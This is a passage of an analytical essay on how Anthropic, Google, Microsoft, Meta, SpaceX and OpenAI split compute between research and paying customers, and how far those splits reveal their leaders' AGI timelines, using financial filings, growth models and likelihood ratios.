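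Profit could also explain the limits. Forrester describes AI use as still partly subsidised and doesn't expect the subsidy to last under investors' scrutiny. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for heavy use, so limiting that use costs Anthropic little revenue. According to Sacra, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and 21% came from subscriptions.

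In the third quarter Anthropic also bought expensive compute to avoid turning more customers away. This suggests that its leaders valued compute for both research and customers at well above the ordinary price of a chip. They could have taken chips from research instead of paying the higher price if they had cared only about revenue, or used all the new chips for research if they had cared only about that.

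The price cuts are harder to reconcile with a strong preference for research. A company that wants to free up chips for its researchers can raise prices, which reduces demand and brings in more money from each customer who stays. Anthropic instead cut prices when compute was scarce. But OpenAI was cutting prices too, and customers who left for a rival might not have come back.

Customers move quickly to newer models, according to Lorica. Models that Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes the drop in growth, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, partly to Anthropic's models having fallen behind in practical quality. If he is right, Anthropic would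 need to spend heavily on research just to keep its customers, whether or not its leaders expected AGI.

Anthropic has also restricted access to its strongest models, but this looks like a precaution against misuse and is poor evidence about compute or timelines. In 2026, it offered Mythos 5.1 only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, fields where AI could help attackers. Sacra explains that Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sold generally, is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Customers could therefore buy most of what Mythos could do, and Anthropic still had to find the compute to serve them, unlike the leading company in *AI 2027*, which saves its strongest models for its own researchers.

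Unlike OpenAI, which has tested ads, Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl campaign to keep Claude free of them. By the test that Hassabis applied to OpenAI, this would suggest that Anthropic expects AGI soon. It is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay by use, so it gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would.

### The plan to speed up research with AI

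Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Franzen describes a longer-term aim of running millions of copies of Claude at once, each working independently for long periods, and notes that the prospectus repeats Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses.

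Anthropic strengthened its language in the November amendment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it has set for itself, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo reports that the company now thinks it may "imminently" reach that threshold. The passage is in the prospectus's list of risks, and such lists prove little on their own, but it refers to Anthropic's own estimates, and METR's findings support it. It is probably the best evidence in the prospectus that the company's leaders believe what they say about timelines.

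The plan doesn't require a high R&D share. PitchBook reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. That use of Claude probably takes only a small part of the company's compute, just as researchers' agents take only a small part of OpenAI's.

Amodei's forecasts fit almost any of the estimated R&D shares. With fourfold growth and logarithmic returns to research, the growth model gives an R&D share of 36% for a two-year timeline and 16% for four and a half years, the average of his whole forecast. If research also brings in customers, both shares rise to between 50% and 60%. All of these fall within the 14% to 74% range consistent with the third-quarter accounts. Showing that Amodei doesn't believe his forecast would require knowing what serving customers costs Anthropic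 and which model he uses.

The change over time is a little more informative. The R&D share probably fell between 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic's statements about AI improving itself became stronger. As at Z.ai, customer demand explains the fall better than any loss of hope about AGI. Revenue was about 12 times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while total compute spending rose only about fivefold.

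### Whether Anthropic needs its customers

Amodei's point that a company needs revenue to keep buying compute explains less now that Anthropic has so much money. At the end of September 2026 it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Mowshowitz points out that it had spent very little of what it had raised, with $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had in the middle of the year.

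In November, Anthropic planned to raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees by selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Anthropic could afford to move compute from customers to research. If serving customers cost 40% of revenue in the third quarter, the R&D share was 31%. To raise it to 50%, Anthropic would have had to move about $1.9 billion of compute and give up about $4.6 billion of revenue. Over a year, the lost revenue would be about $18 billion, or a seventh of its cash and short-term investments. A company that expected a country of geniuses within three years, and thought that more research chips would bring it sooner or keep rivals from getting there first, might consider that a good trade. If Anthropic's true R&D share was in this range, I think its leaders' choice not to make the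 trade is the best evidence in these figures that they have longer timelines or see less value in extra research compute.

Anthropic's contracts weaken that inference. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months of September 2026. Sacra's figures imply that about $378 billion more is due by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. That is well above $80 billion, Sacra's estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October.

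If Anthropic lost all its customers and had to pay these bills and about $7 billion a year in salaries, its cash and short-term investments would last until early 2028. Money from the new shares would extend that to about autumn 2028. The money would last longer if the bills started small and grew, as they probably will. Both dates fall within the period when Amodei expects the country of geniuses, so premise 4 of the argument about beliefs holds for Anthropic in the narrow sense that it could survive without customers until AGI arrived, if AGI arrived when Amodei expects.

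But Anthropic would be risking the company on that date. Franzen reports that if it fails to meet some of its obligations, it could default on other agreements and lose access to compute. Its investors also paid for a business with fast-growing revenue. In the first half of 2026, when revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, Anthropic raised $110.8 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It could hardly count on raising that much again after turning its customers away.

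## Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic can't easily turn its customers away because it has no other business. Google, Microsoft and Meta have other businesses, such as advertising and office software, that could pay for a great deal of AI research, so premise 4 of the argument about beliefs is strongest for them. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also sells satellite internet access and now owns xAI, which makes the Grok models.

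These companies also have more uses for a chip. They can give it to their own AI lab, use it for products such as web search, or rent it to an outside customer, possibly a rival lab. To estimate a lab's R&D share, outsiders first have to work out how much of the parent company's compute the lab gets.

Epoch AI estimated the total for each lab in December 2025, counting research, training and inference together.

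| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The top of the range is about 2.5 times the bottom for Google DeepMind and Meta, but only 1.3 times for SpaceX. SpaceX's AI division mostly used two Memphis sites that outsiders know well, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Google and Meta own far more chips than their labs use, and neither fully discloses how it divides them.

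### Google

Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that about four million of them were running, because new chips take time to install.

In February 2026 Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that just over half of its machine-learning compute that year would go to the cloud business, according to MarketBeat. The rest would go to Google DeepMind, search and advertising, and newer ventures. In March she put the cloud share at "approximately half or just over half", in remarks published by Alphabet.

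Google's cloud business includes the Gemini models that companies pay to use, which Google DeepMind makes, as well as chips that Google rents out for any purpose. The other half of Google's compute does not all go to Google DeepMind, because it includes the systems that rank search results and choose ads, which have little to do with AGI. The following figures are invented, but they fit both Ashkenazi's statement and Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute.

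| Use | Share of Google's AI compute |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's research and training | 15% |
| Gemini for the public | 10% |
| Gemini for cloud customers | 15% |
| Chips rented to cloud customers | 35% |
| Search, ads and other products | 25% |

The R&D share is 38% counting only research and Gemini, 15% counting Google's whole fleet, and 60% leaving out search, ads and the entire cloud business. Ashkenazi's statement implies that Google uses at most about half of its AI compute for research. But even a quarter of the fleet would be a million H100-equivalents, probably more than OpenAI had for R&D at the end of 2025.

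Ashkenazi also explained in March how Alphabet divides its compute. It estimates the return on each use, from cloud contracts, where the return is near and fairly certain, to early experiments, such as its driverless car company Waymo was years ago. She described Gemini as a foundation for the whole company. Under this method, a belief that AGI is near would affect the division only if someone turned it into an expected return that could compete with the return on a signed contract.

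Google's choice is roughly what the argument would lead us to expect, given that Hassabis, its lab chief, expects AGI in 5 to 10 years. But he doesn't make that choice alone, and a cloud company that gave no thought to AGI might have made the same one.

Google's cloud customers include its closest competitors. Anthropic rents Google's TPU chips, and signed up for several more gigawatts in April 2026. OpenAI and Meta both signed cloud deals with Google in 2025. Google also backs some of the debt for Anthropic's data centres. A company that thought AGI was close, and that the first to build it would take most of the value, would have good reason to refuse this business. But Google may reason that Anthropic would find chips elsewhere, and it owns shares in Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic built AGI first.

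Google also buys compute from a rival. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). That is about $11 billion a year, which is small compared with the $175 billion to $185 billion in capital spending that Alphabet planned in February for 2026. If Google DeepMind uses this compute, Google is paying one rival to replace compute that it rents to others. If cloud customers use it, Google is reselling it. Either way, Google was short of compute and chose to buy more instead of turning customers away.

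### Microsoft

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has been unusually open about how the company ranks research against customers. On the January 2026 earnings call, she said that new GPUs go first to the company's own AI products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, whose use was growing quickly (Microsoft 2026). Research and product development come next, including chips for the AI specialists Microsoft had been hiring. The rest go to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents computing to other companies.

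This order cost Microsoft some revenue. Azure had grown 39% in a year, and Hood said the figure would have been "over 40" if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to it. The sacrifice may be larger than that one-point gap, because she gave only a lower limit and chips installed late in that period had little time to earn anything. She also had a reason to attribute Azure's growth rate to a deliberate choice rather than weak sales, because an analyst had just told her that investors were worried about fast-growing capital spending and slower growth at Azure.

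Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made a similar argument three months earlier. He said the company had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run, and that whenever it turned down business, he felt better the next day (CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). In January he told investors to think of compute as R&D too.

Neither executive needs to expect AGI soon to justify this, because a software company that pays OpenAI and Anthropic for models has an ordinary commercial reason to develop its own. In his prepared remarks in January, Nadella talked about the spread of AI through the economy and gave no date for AGI.

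The ranking also understates how much research runs on Microsoft's chips. OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of the $625 billion in commercial orders that Microsoft had yet to fulfill. When OpenAI trains a model on Azure, Microsoft counts the chips as serving a customer, while OpenAI counts them as doing R&D. Adding up the companies' R&D shares without allowing for this would miss research or count some chips twice.

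Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI. Its leaders could expect AGI within a few years and still sensibly give Azure most of their chips, if they think OpenAI is more likely to build it than their own researchers.

### Meta

Meta doesn't have a large cloud business, so its main choice is how to divide compute between its AI lab and its social networks. Facebook and Instagram use recommender systems, models that choose which posts and ads each person sees. These systems now rely on the same basic design as chatbots and run on the same kind of chips.

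Third-party estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that Meta split its compute roughly evenly between recommender systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then began hiring leading researchers for the new Superintelligence Labs, offering them very high pay and promising "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the balance has since shifted a long way towards frontier AI.

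Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute available to Meta's AI lab is equal to about 43% of that, with a range of 26% to 71%. Meta also began renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave late that year, so not all of the lab's compute comes from chips Meta owns.

Zuckerberg's promise is a sign that he takes superintelligence seriously, but it is weak evidence of when he expects AGI because he made it while recruiting. Researchers care a great deal about how many chips they will have, so a company that is behind has to offer compute to hire them, whatever its leader thinks about timelines. The chips that stay with Instagram are also weak evidence, because they earn the money that pays for the lab and would probably be worth keeping there even if AGI were three years away.

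### SpaceX's deal with Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent compute at both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. SpaceX would receive nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX was also training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to the passage of its stock-market filing quoted in Willison (2026).

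Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was about half of the compute SpaceX's AI division had at the end of 2025, although the fleet had grown by May. SpaceX kept training at Colossus 2, the newer site, so its researchers probably lost less than that fraction suggests.

The price was high. If Colossus 1 were the whole deal, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with about $2 in 2024. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the true price is lower, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium. At that price, an owner might have accepted the deal regardless of his beliefs about AGI.

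Renting out compute quickly became the largest part of SpaceX's AI business, bringing in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion revenue in the second quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment's revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter, which also included Grok and the newly acquired coding company Cursor. Anthropic's fee alone would be about half of the third-quarter total.

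### Why rent chips to a rival

SpaceX needed cash in May. Its AI segment had spent $14 billion more than it brought in during 2025, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. A customer paying $15 billion a year made those shares easier to sell. But the sale raised about $86 billion, SpaceX ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities, and within weeks it had signed another $6.7 billion of rentals covering six months.

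SpaceX still spends money quickly. Its capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, and by October it expected $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. At the fourth-quarter rate, $100 billion would last about eight months without any revenue. However, much of the spending pays for compute that SpaceX intends to rent out, so its need for cash comes partly from that choice.

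Rentals also seem to be very profitable. Morningstar, using an analysis by the research firm PitchBook, calculated that SpaceX could earn back its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. That assumes a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which must leave out most of the cost of the chips. In the second quarter, SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure while its capacity rose from 1 gigawatt to 1.4. That is about $40 million per added megawatt, though some of the money went toward later capacity. Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, told investors that new compute pays for itself in less than a year, which is more believable and still very fast.

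Morningstar thinks the deal reflects badly on Grok. It argues that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company renting the servers that train Grok. Morningstar describes the chips as dormant capacity, but the newsletter capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, doubts that SpaceX had much to spare by June, when it signed with Google. Anthropic's agreement already covered parts of both sites, and SpaceX had warned investors that it needed many more AI chips than it could get.

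The rule from the argument's third premise helps to separate doubt about AGI from doubt about Grok. It compares the value of a better chance of reaching AGI first with the revenue given up, which here is $15 billion a year. If Musk valued being first at $1 trillion, renting out the chips would make sense only if using them for a year would raise Grok's chance by less than 1.5 percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because the chips may also help Anthropic reach AGI first.

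So either Musk puts a fairly low value on being first, or he thinks the extra chips would do little for Grok. His public statements make the second explanation more likely. On the August call, according to SpaceX's transcript (2026), he praised Anthropic's Claude 4.5 as a milestone and a shock to the system. He also said that by the end of 2027 there might be no digital task that AI couldn't do. Someone who believes that, but sees a rival's models ahead of his own, could reasonably decide that the chips are worth less to his own researchers than the rival will pay for them.

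### The 90-day clause

The deal may also have let SpaceX collect rent until its researchers had something worth running on hundreds of thousands more chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the 90-day notice clause, which is also in the Google contract, lets SpaceX take its compute back if it suddenly needs it for Grok. If that happened after 18 months, SpaceX would have earned about $22 billion and would have to wait three months to get the chips back.

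Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the clause could also be a curse, because the customers can leave if they find cheaper compute. The Anthropic and Google deals add up to about $75 billion over their full terms, but SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The customers' right to cancel is probably the main reason for the gap.

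The clause weakens the inference from renting to long timelines. A company that committed to renting out its chips for three years would be showing that it didn't expect to need them, but SpaceX committed for only three months at a time, which is compatible with expecting AGI next year. Anthropic accepted that a competitor could remove a large part of its compute at 90 days' notice, which shows how badly it wanted chips in May.

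### Musk's 10%

On the August call with investors, an analyst asked how much of the next year's new compute SpaceX would have to keep for training Grok. Musk answered that he expected the share to fall over time, to "maybe 10% of our compute", with far more going to inference or to outside customers. If SpaceX were renting out chips only until AGI came near, it should instead plan to take them back in 2027.

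This is the sharpest mismatch between a forecast and a division of compute at any of these companies. Both come from Musk, who has much more control over SpaceX than Hassabis has over Google, so inferring beliefs from the division of compute should work better here than almost anywhere else.

In the growth model, a company that earns back the cost of its chips in a year and spends all its earnings on more chips has a growth rate *g* of 1. At the time of the call, the end of 2027 was about 1.4 years away. At that growth rate, and with logarithmic returns to research, SpaceX should already have been giving research 71% of its compute. If chips paid for themselves in only four months, the share would be 24%, rising to 33% by January 2027. No plausible payback period gives a share that falls to 10% as AGI approaches.

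Research can get more compute even as its share falls. Musk expects SpaceX to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, and by October the company was confident of adding 10 gigawatts during that year. A tenth of 10 gigawatts is 1 gigawatt, as much as SpaceX had in total in early 2026. Musk guessed that Nvidia's newest chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt, presumably each year, so keeping 1 gigawatt for Grok would mean giving up $30 billion to $50 billion of revenue, much more than the $15 billion SpaceX would have lost by refusing Anthropic.

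The 10% also covers only Grok training, so it may leave out experiments and synthetic data. It is a share of all of SpaceX's compute, including what the company rents out. If SpaceX rented out 60% of its compute and used 30% to serve Grok's users, the remaining 10% for R&D would be 25% of the compute it didn't rent out.

Musk's forecasts deserve some skepticism too. On the same call he gave a target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027 and immediately added that he didn't think SpaceX would reach it. His remark about digital tasks may also be a target he doesn't expect to reach. He gave the 10% figure off the cuff, to an analyst who needed a number for a financial model. SpaceX was also newly listed, and its investors would have liked to hear that most of the chips would earn money.

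But Musk could believe both statements. He told investors that even an old H100 might eventually run an AI as useful as a human engineer, and that demand for compute was growing about 200% a year. If he is right, chips will become far more valuable as AGI arrives, whoever makes the best model. Owning 10 gigawatts would then itself be a bet on AGI, and the 90-day clause would let SpaceX raise the rent. SpaceX also has less commercial need for research than OpenAI or Anthropic, because Anthropic will pay for the chips whether or not Grok improves.

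Musk forecasts AGI several years earlier than Hassabis does, yet he expects to give training a smaller share of SpaceX's compute than Google might plausibly give research. Ranking the two companies' timelines by those shares could easily put them in the wrong order. The shares are better evidence of where each company expects to make its money. SpaceX's lab is behind, but the company is good at building data centres quickly, and its division of compute fits those two facts at least as well as it fits any date for AGI.

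## How much the figures should change an estimate of what companies expect

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders expect AGI within a few years, then learns that the company splits its compute evenly between research and customers. How far the estimate should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an even split if the leaders expect AGI within a few years, divided by the probability of an even split if they don't.

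Suppose there are 200 companies. The leaders of 100 expect AGI within a few years, and 32 of those companies split their compute evenly between research and customers. The leaders of the other 100 expect AGI much later, and 40 of those companies split it evenly. The likelihood ratio is 32% ÷ 40%, or 0.8. Of the 72 companies with an even split, 32 have leaders who expect AGI within a few years. An outsider who learns only that a company has an even split should therefore lower the estimated probability that its leaders expect AGI that soon from 50% to about 44%.

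The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

An 80% chance is the same as odds of 4 to 1. A ratio of 0.8 lowers those odds to 3.2 to 1, or about 76%.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
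| 0.8 | 17% | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | 71% | 91% | 98% |

The 32% and 40% are invented, and an even split could suggest either a long or a short timeline, depending on the model. In the growth model where research also brings in customers, the best R&D share is 52% with ten years left until AGI and 58% with two, so an even split would be slightly more common at companies with long timelines. If research has logarithmic returns and doesn't bring in customers, the best share is 7% with ten years left and 36% with two, so an even split would suggest a short timeline.

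Errors in the published figures move the ratio closer to 1. If outsiders recognise an even split 60% of the time and mistake another split for an even one 20% of the time, the chance that they report an even split is 33% under a short timeline (0.6 × 32% + 0.2 × 68%) and 36% under a long one (0.6 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%). The ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.91, and a 50% estimate that a company expects a short timeline falls only to 48%.

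More figures of the same kind help less than they seem to. Multiplying ten ratios of 0.8 would take an estimate from 50% to under 10%, but this is valid only if the figures are independent given the leaders' timeline. A company that splits its compute evenly this year will have many of the same customers and contracts next year, so a second even split adds little new evidence.

### Why choices during a shortage are the best evidence

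A company's R&D share depends heavily on how many customers it has. Z.ai's share was 95% when it had few customers, but that doesn't show that its leaders expected AGI sooner than OpenAI's did.

Comparing a company's compute split with its split a year earlier controls for whatever has stayed the same, such as its business model and the way it counts compute. It doesn't control for growth in customer demand, which can change the split much faster than the company's leaders change their minds. At Z.ai, research's share of compute fell while the leaders sounded more confident about AGI, and the same probably happened at Anthropic.

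The trend may now be turning. Patel's interview with Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, has a section headed "Labs are shifting compute from inference to R&D". This shift would suggest short timelines if customers were still waiting for compute, but much less so if sales had slowed and researchers were getting the leftover compute. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, almost the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below its internal target.

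The most informative evidence comes from cases where a researcher and a paying customer want the same chip and the company has to refuse one of them. An outsider then knows that there was demand, and may have some idea of how much money the company gave up.

If customers would pay $3 for what a chip produces in an hour and the company gives the chip to its researchers instead, that hour of research must be worth at least $3 to the company. A company that never thought about AGI might make the same choice, because it has to replace its models every few months to keep its customers. If customers would pay $15 and the company still chose research month after month, its need for newer models would be a much less convincing explanation. The choice is therefore stronger evidence about what the company expects when customers would have paid more, and very weak evidence when the company only turned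 away a free user in the middle of the night.

OpenAI's leaders have described favoring research in general but sometimes diverting its compute to products. In October 2025, Altman told the venture capital firm a16z that when there is a constraint, "we almost always prioritize giving the GPUs to research over supporting the product" (a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*). The exception, he said, is when a feature goes viral and OpenAI temporarily moves some chips from research to support it. This had happened in March 2025 with OpenAI's new image generator. Brockman said in a video quoted by Gizmodo that OpenAI had taken "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present".

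Altman's rule is hard to reconcile with the fall in R&D's share of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Both could be true if researchers kept the chips they already had while OpenAI used most of its newly rented chips to serve customers. But the rule would then protect only existing chips, making it a weaker commitment to research than it sounds.

Brockman's account is better evidence because it describes something OpenAI did. Leaders certain that AGI was two years away might have let the image generator run slowly, so OpenAI's decision counts a little towards long timelines. The loss to research was temporary, though, and people who can't use a new product in its first week may never come back. Brockman was also arguing for more data centres.

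Anthropic's limits on peak-hour use are better evidence that it had bought compute cautiously than that it put research first. The limits did risk sending frustrated customers to OpenAI, which responded by saying that it would double its own limits, according to Axios. But Anthropic reportedly also schedules training around peak hours, so some research was probably already making way for customers when they hit the limits.

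### Other reasons the split can change

Many things can change a company's R&D share while its leaders' beliefs stay the same. Some of them leave evidence that an outsider can look for.

| Cause | Usual effect on the R&D share | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| A surge in demand | Falls | R&D compute keeps growing, and the company limits usage or rents chips at short notice |
| Preparing to sell shares to the public | Falls | The change starts around the filing and also affects ads and side projects |
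| Higher chip prices | Rises or falls, depending on who uses the expensive chips | The share hardly changes when measured in H100-equivalents |
| Contract terms | Rises when new capacity arrives, then falls | The rise coincides with a start date in the company's filings |
| The cost of a new model | Rises before a release and falls after it | The share returns to its old level over a full cycle of models |
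| Safety work | Either | The company announces a pause or reports the cost of monitoring |

Demand for compute can surge without new customers. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced new pricing tiers. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, took them as a sign that the company was short of compute, because always-on assistants are expensive to run. An assistant that works all day for one subscriber can use far more compute than a chatbot that answers a few questions, so total usage is a better way to check for a surge than the number of users.

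OpenAI's plan to sell shares has probably affected its priorities. In a memo that Bloomberg reported in December 2026, Brockman told staff that revenue would be their most important business metric because the company was going public. He added that the more efficiently OpenAI used compute, "the more we can put compute to revenue-generating purposes". OpenAI also needed money. Yildirim cites reports that it expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and was struggling to close a funding round whose target had already fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion.

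Brockman seems to expect very fast change and to want revenue before it arrives. He wrote in the memo that "two years is an eternity in AI (especially these upcoming two years!)" and told staff that most projects should take about six months. The memo's instructions alone would suggest that OpenAI's leaders had stopped expecting AGI soon, but the likelihood ratio for the whole memo is probably close to 1.

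The same pressure was visible in March 2026, when Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes the company's tests of ads as a move to impress potential investors. If a company's R&D share rises again after it goes public, then preparing for the sale probably explains some of the earlier fall. But the share could stay low even if those preparations did contribute to the fall, because a listed company still has shareholders to please.

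Outsiders can most easily detect the effect of chip prices when a company discloses what it paid. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter of 2026, largely because of expensive short-term compute. The margin could have fallen this way even if Anthropic had moved no chips between research and customers.

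Contracts make it hard for a company to give up compute that it no longer needs. According to Forlini, Anthropic has $417 billion of compute deals that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. Kahn points out that its customers can leave at any time. If many of them did, Anthropic would still be paying for the chips, and its researchers could use more of them. An outsider might mistake the resulting rise in its R&D share for growing confidence about AGI.

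The compute used to train a new model distorts the figures mainly because of its timing. A final training run lasts only a few months, so the share of compute a company uses for research might look high in the spring and low in the autumn. Averaging over the whole period between two major models removes most of this effect.

Safety work can also change the split, and outsiders don't know whether a company counts it as R&D. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for R&D and 40 for customers, and monitoring adds 20% to the compute its R&D needs. If the total for R&D and monitoring stays at 60 units, researchers get 50 and monitoring takes 10. The R&D share is still 60% if the company counts monitoring as R&D, but 50 ÷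 90, or 56%, if it leaves monitoring out of both categories.

### Ranking the observations

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for the observations below. The numbers are rough judgements, given as an illustration of how the observations compare.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | A 50% estimate becomes | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving compute falls suddenly while demand is high | 5 | 83% | An accident, or a model withdrawn for safety |
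| The company rents out chips for years and can't take them back | 0.3 | 23% | A weak research team, or too many chips |
| It turns away well-paying customers for months to keep research running | 3 | 75% | It has to keep up with rivals' models |
| It keeps its strongest model for internal use | 2 | 67% | Safety, or the cost of serving the model |
| It moves chips from research to customers during a shortage | 0.7 | 41% | A brief rush of new users |
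| It splits compute evenly | 0.8 | 44% | The number of customers it has |
| It rents out chips that it can take back at 90 days' notice | 0.8 | 44% | A good price |
| Its R&D share falls while demand grows | 0.9 | 47% | New customers |

A sudden fall in serving is at the top because the growth model predicts it only for the last months before AGI, and a company with a long timeline would have little reason to drop its customers all at once. Even a company with a short timeline would be unlikely to do so in any particular year, because it has lease payments to make and its leaders may not be sure of the date. If the chance of such a fall in a given year is 10% under a short timeline and 2% under a long one, where the cause would be something like an accident, the ratio is 5.

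No published figures show an AI company doing this. On the same assumptions, a year without a sudden fall has a ratio of 90% ÷ 98%, or 0.92, which lowers a 50% estimate only to 48%. So even if their leaders were sincere, companies would rarely abandon their customers, which is a possible answer to critics who ask why none has.

If a fall did happen, the important thing would be how the company then used the chips. After an accident, many of them might be idle or running safety tests. A company preparing for AGI would use them to run experiments and AI researchers within days. Outsiders could learn something from data centres' electricity use, but they couldn't use it to distinguish safety tests from experiments.

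The leading company in *AI 2027* keeps its strongest model for itself, but a real company might do the same because the model is too dangerous to release. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. According to Parekh's summary of the report, which relied on more than two dozen sources, the debate inside both companies ranged from keeping future models internal to not training new ones at all. The companies' leaders may not share these employees' views. Still, people who fear their own models this much probably expect very capable AI soon, so a decision to hold back a model for safety would be some evidence of short timelines.

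A company might also decide not to release a model that works for days at a time because few customers would pay what it costs to run. Parekh compares a 36-hour research run, which uses about 31 million tokens worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices, with a subscriber who uses a $200 monthly plan as heavily as possible. The subscriber gets about 3 million tokens in the same 36 hours.

How the company treats the model can help distinguish between these explanations. If it is holding the model back for safety, it will probably limit internal use as well, or offer the model to customers it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. If the reason is cost, it can sell access at a high price. If it uses the model heavily itself while leaving customers on an older one they would pay to replace, that would suggest it wants the research advantage for itself, and the ratio might then be 4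 or 5. Holding back a model needn't change the R&D share much, since customers still need chips for the older model.

If a company couldn't get its chips back in time to use them for research, renting them out suggests that it expects AGI to be far off. SpaceX's May 2026 deal with Anthropic let either company leave at 90 days' notice. Forlini reports that by October Anthropic had signed a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, well over twice the value of the original agreement. SpaceX now relies more on rent, so the rentals are somewhat stronger evidence that Musk puts little value on extra research by his own lab, but not stronger evidence of when he expects AGI.

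Smaller developers may be renting out chips because they overcommitted. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raises this possibility, citing brokers who have noticed AI start-ups quietly looking for ways out of excess rented capacity. If they did overcommit, their rentals mostly show that they misjudged how much compute they would need. Price and publicity could help identify such cases. SpaceX rented out sought-after chips at a high price and announced it to investors, whereas a start-up with too much capacity would usually accept a loss and keep quiet.

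### Three readings of the record

One reading is that the leaders don't believe their own timelines. Newport drew this conclusion from Sora, and people discussing *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas* on the forum LessWrong made similar arguments. One of them thought the simplest explanation was that progress was stalling, because larger training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains and reasoning models were too inefficient to scale. That explanation now looks weaker, because METR's findings at Anthropic contradict it and OpenAI has since closed Sora. In April, Brockman explained the company's focus on language models by saying that the technology "is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

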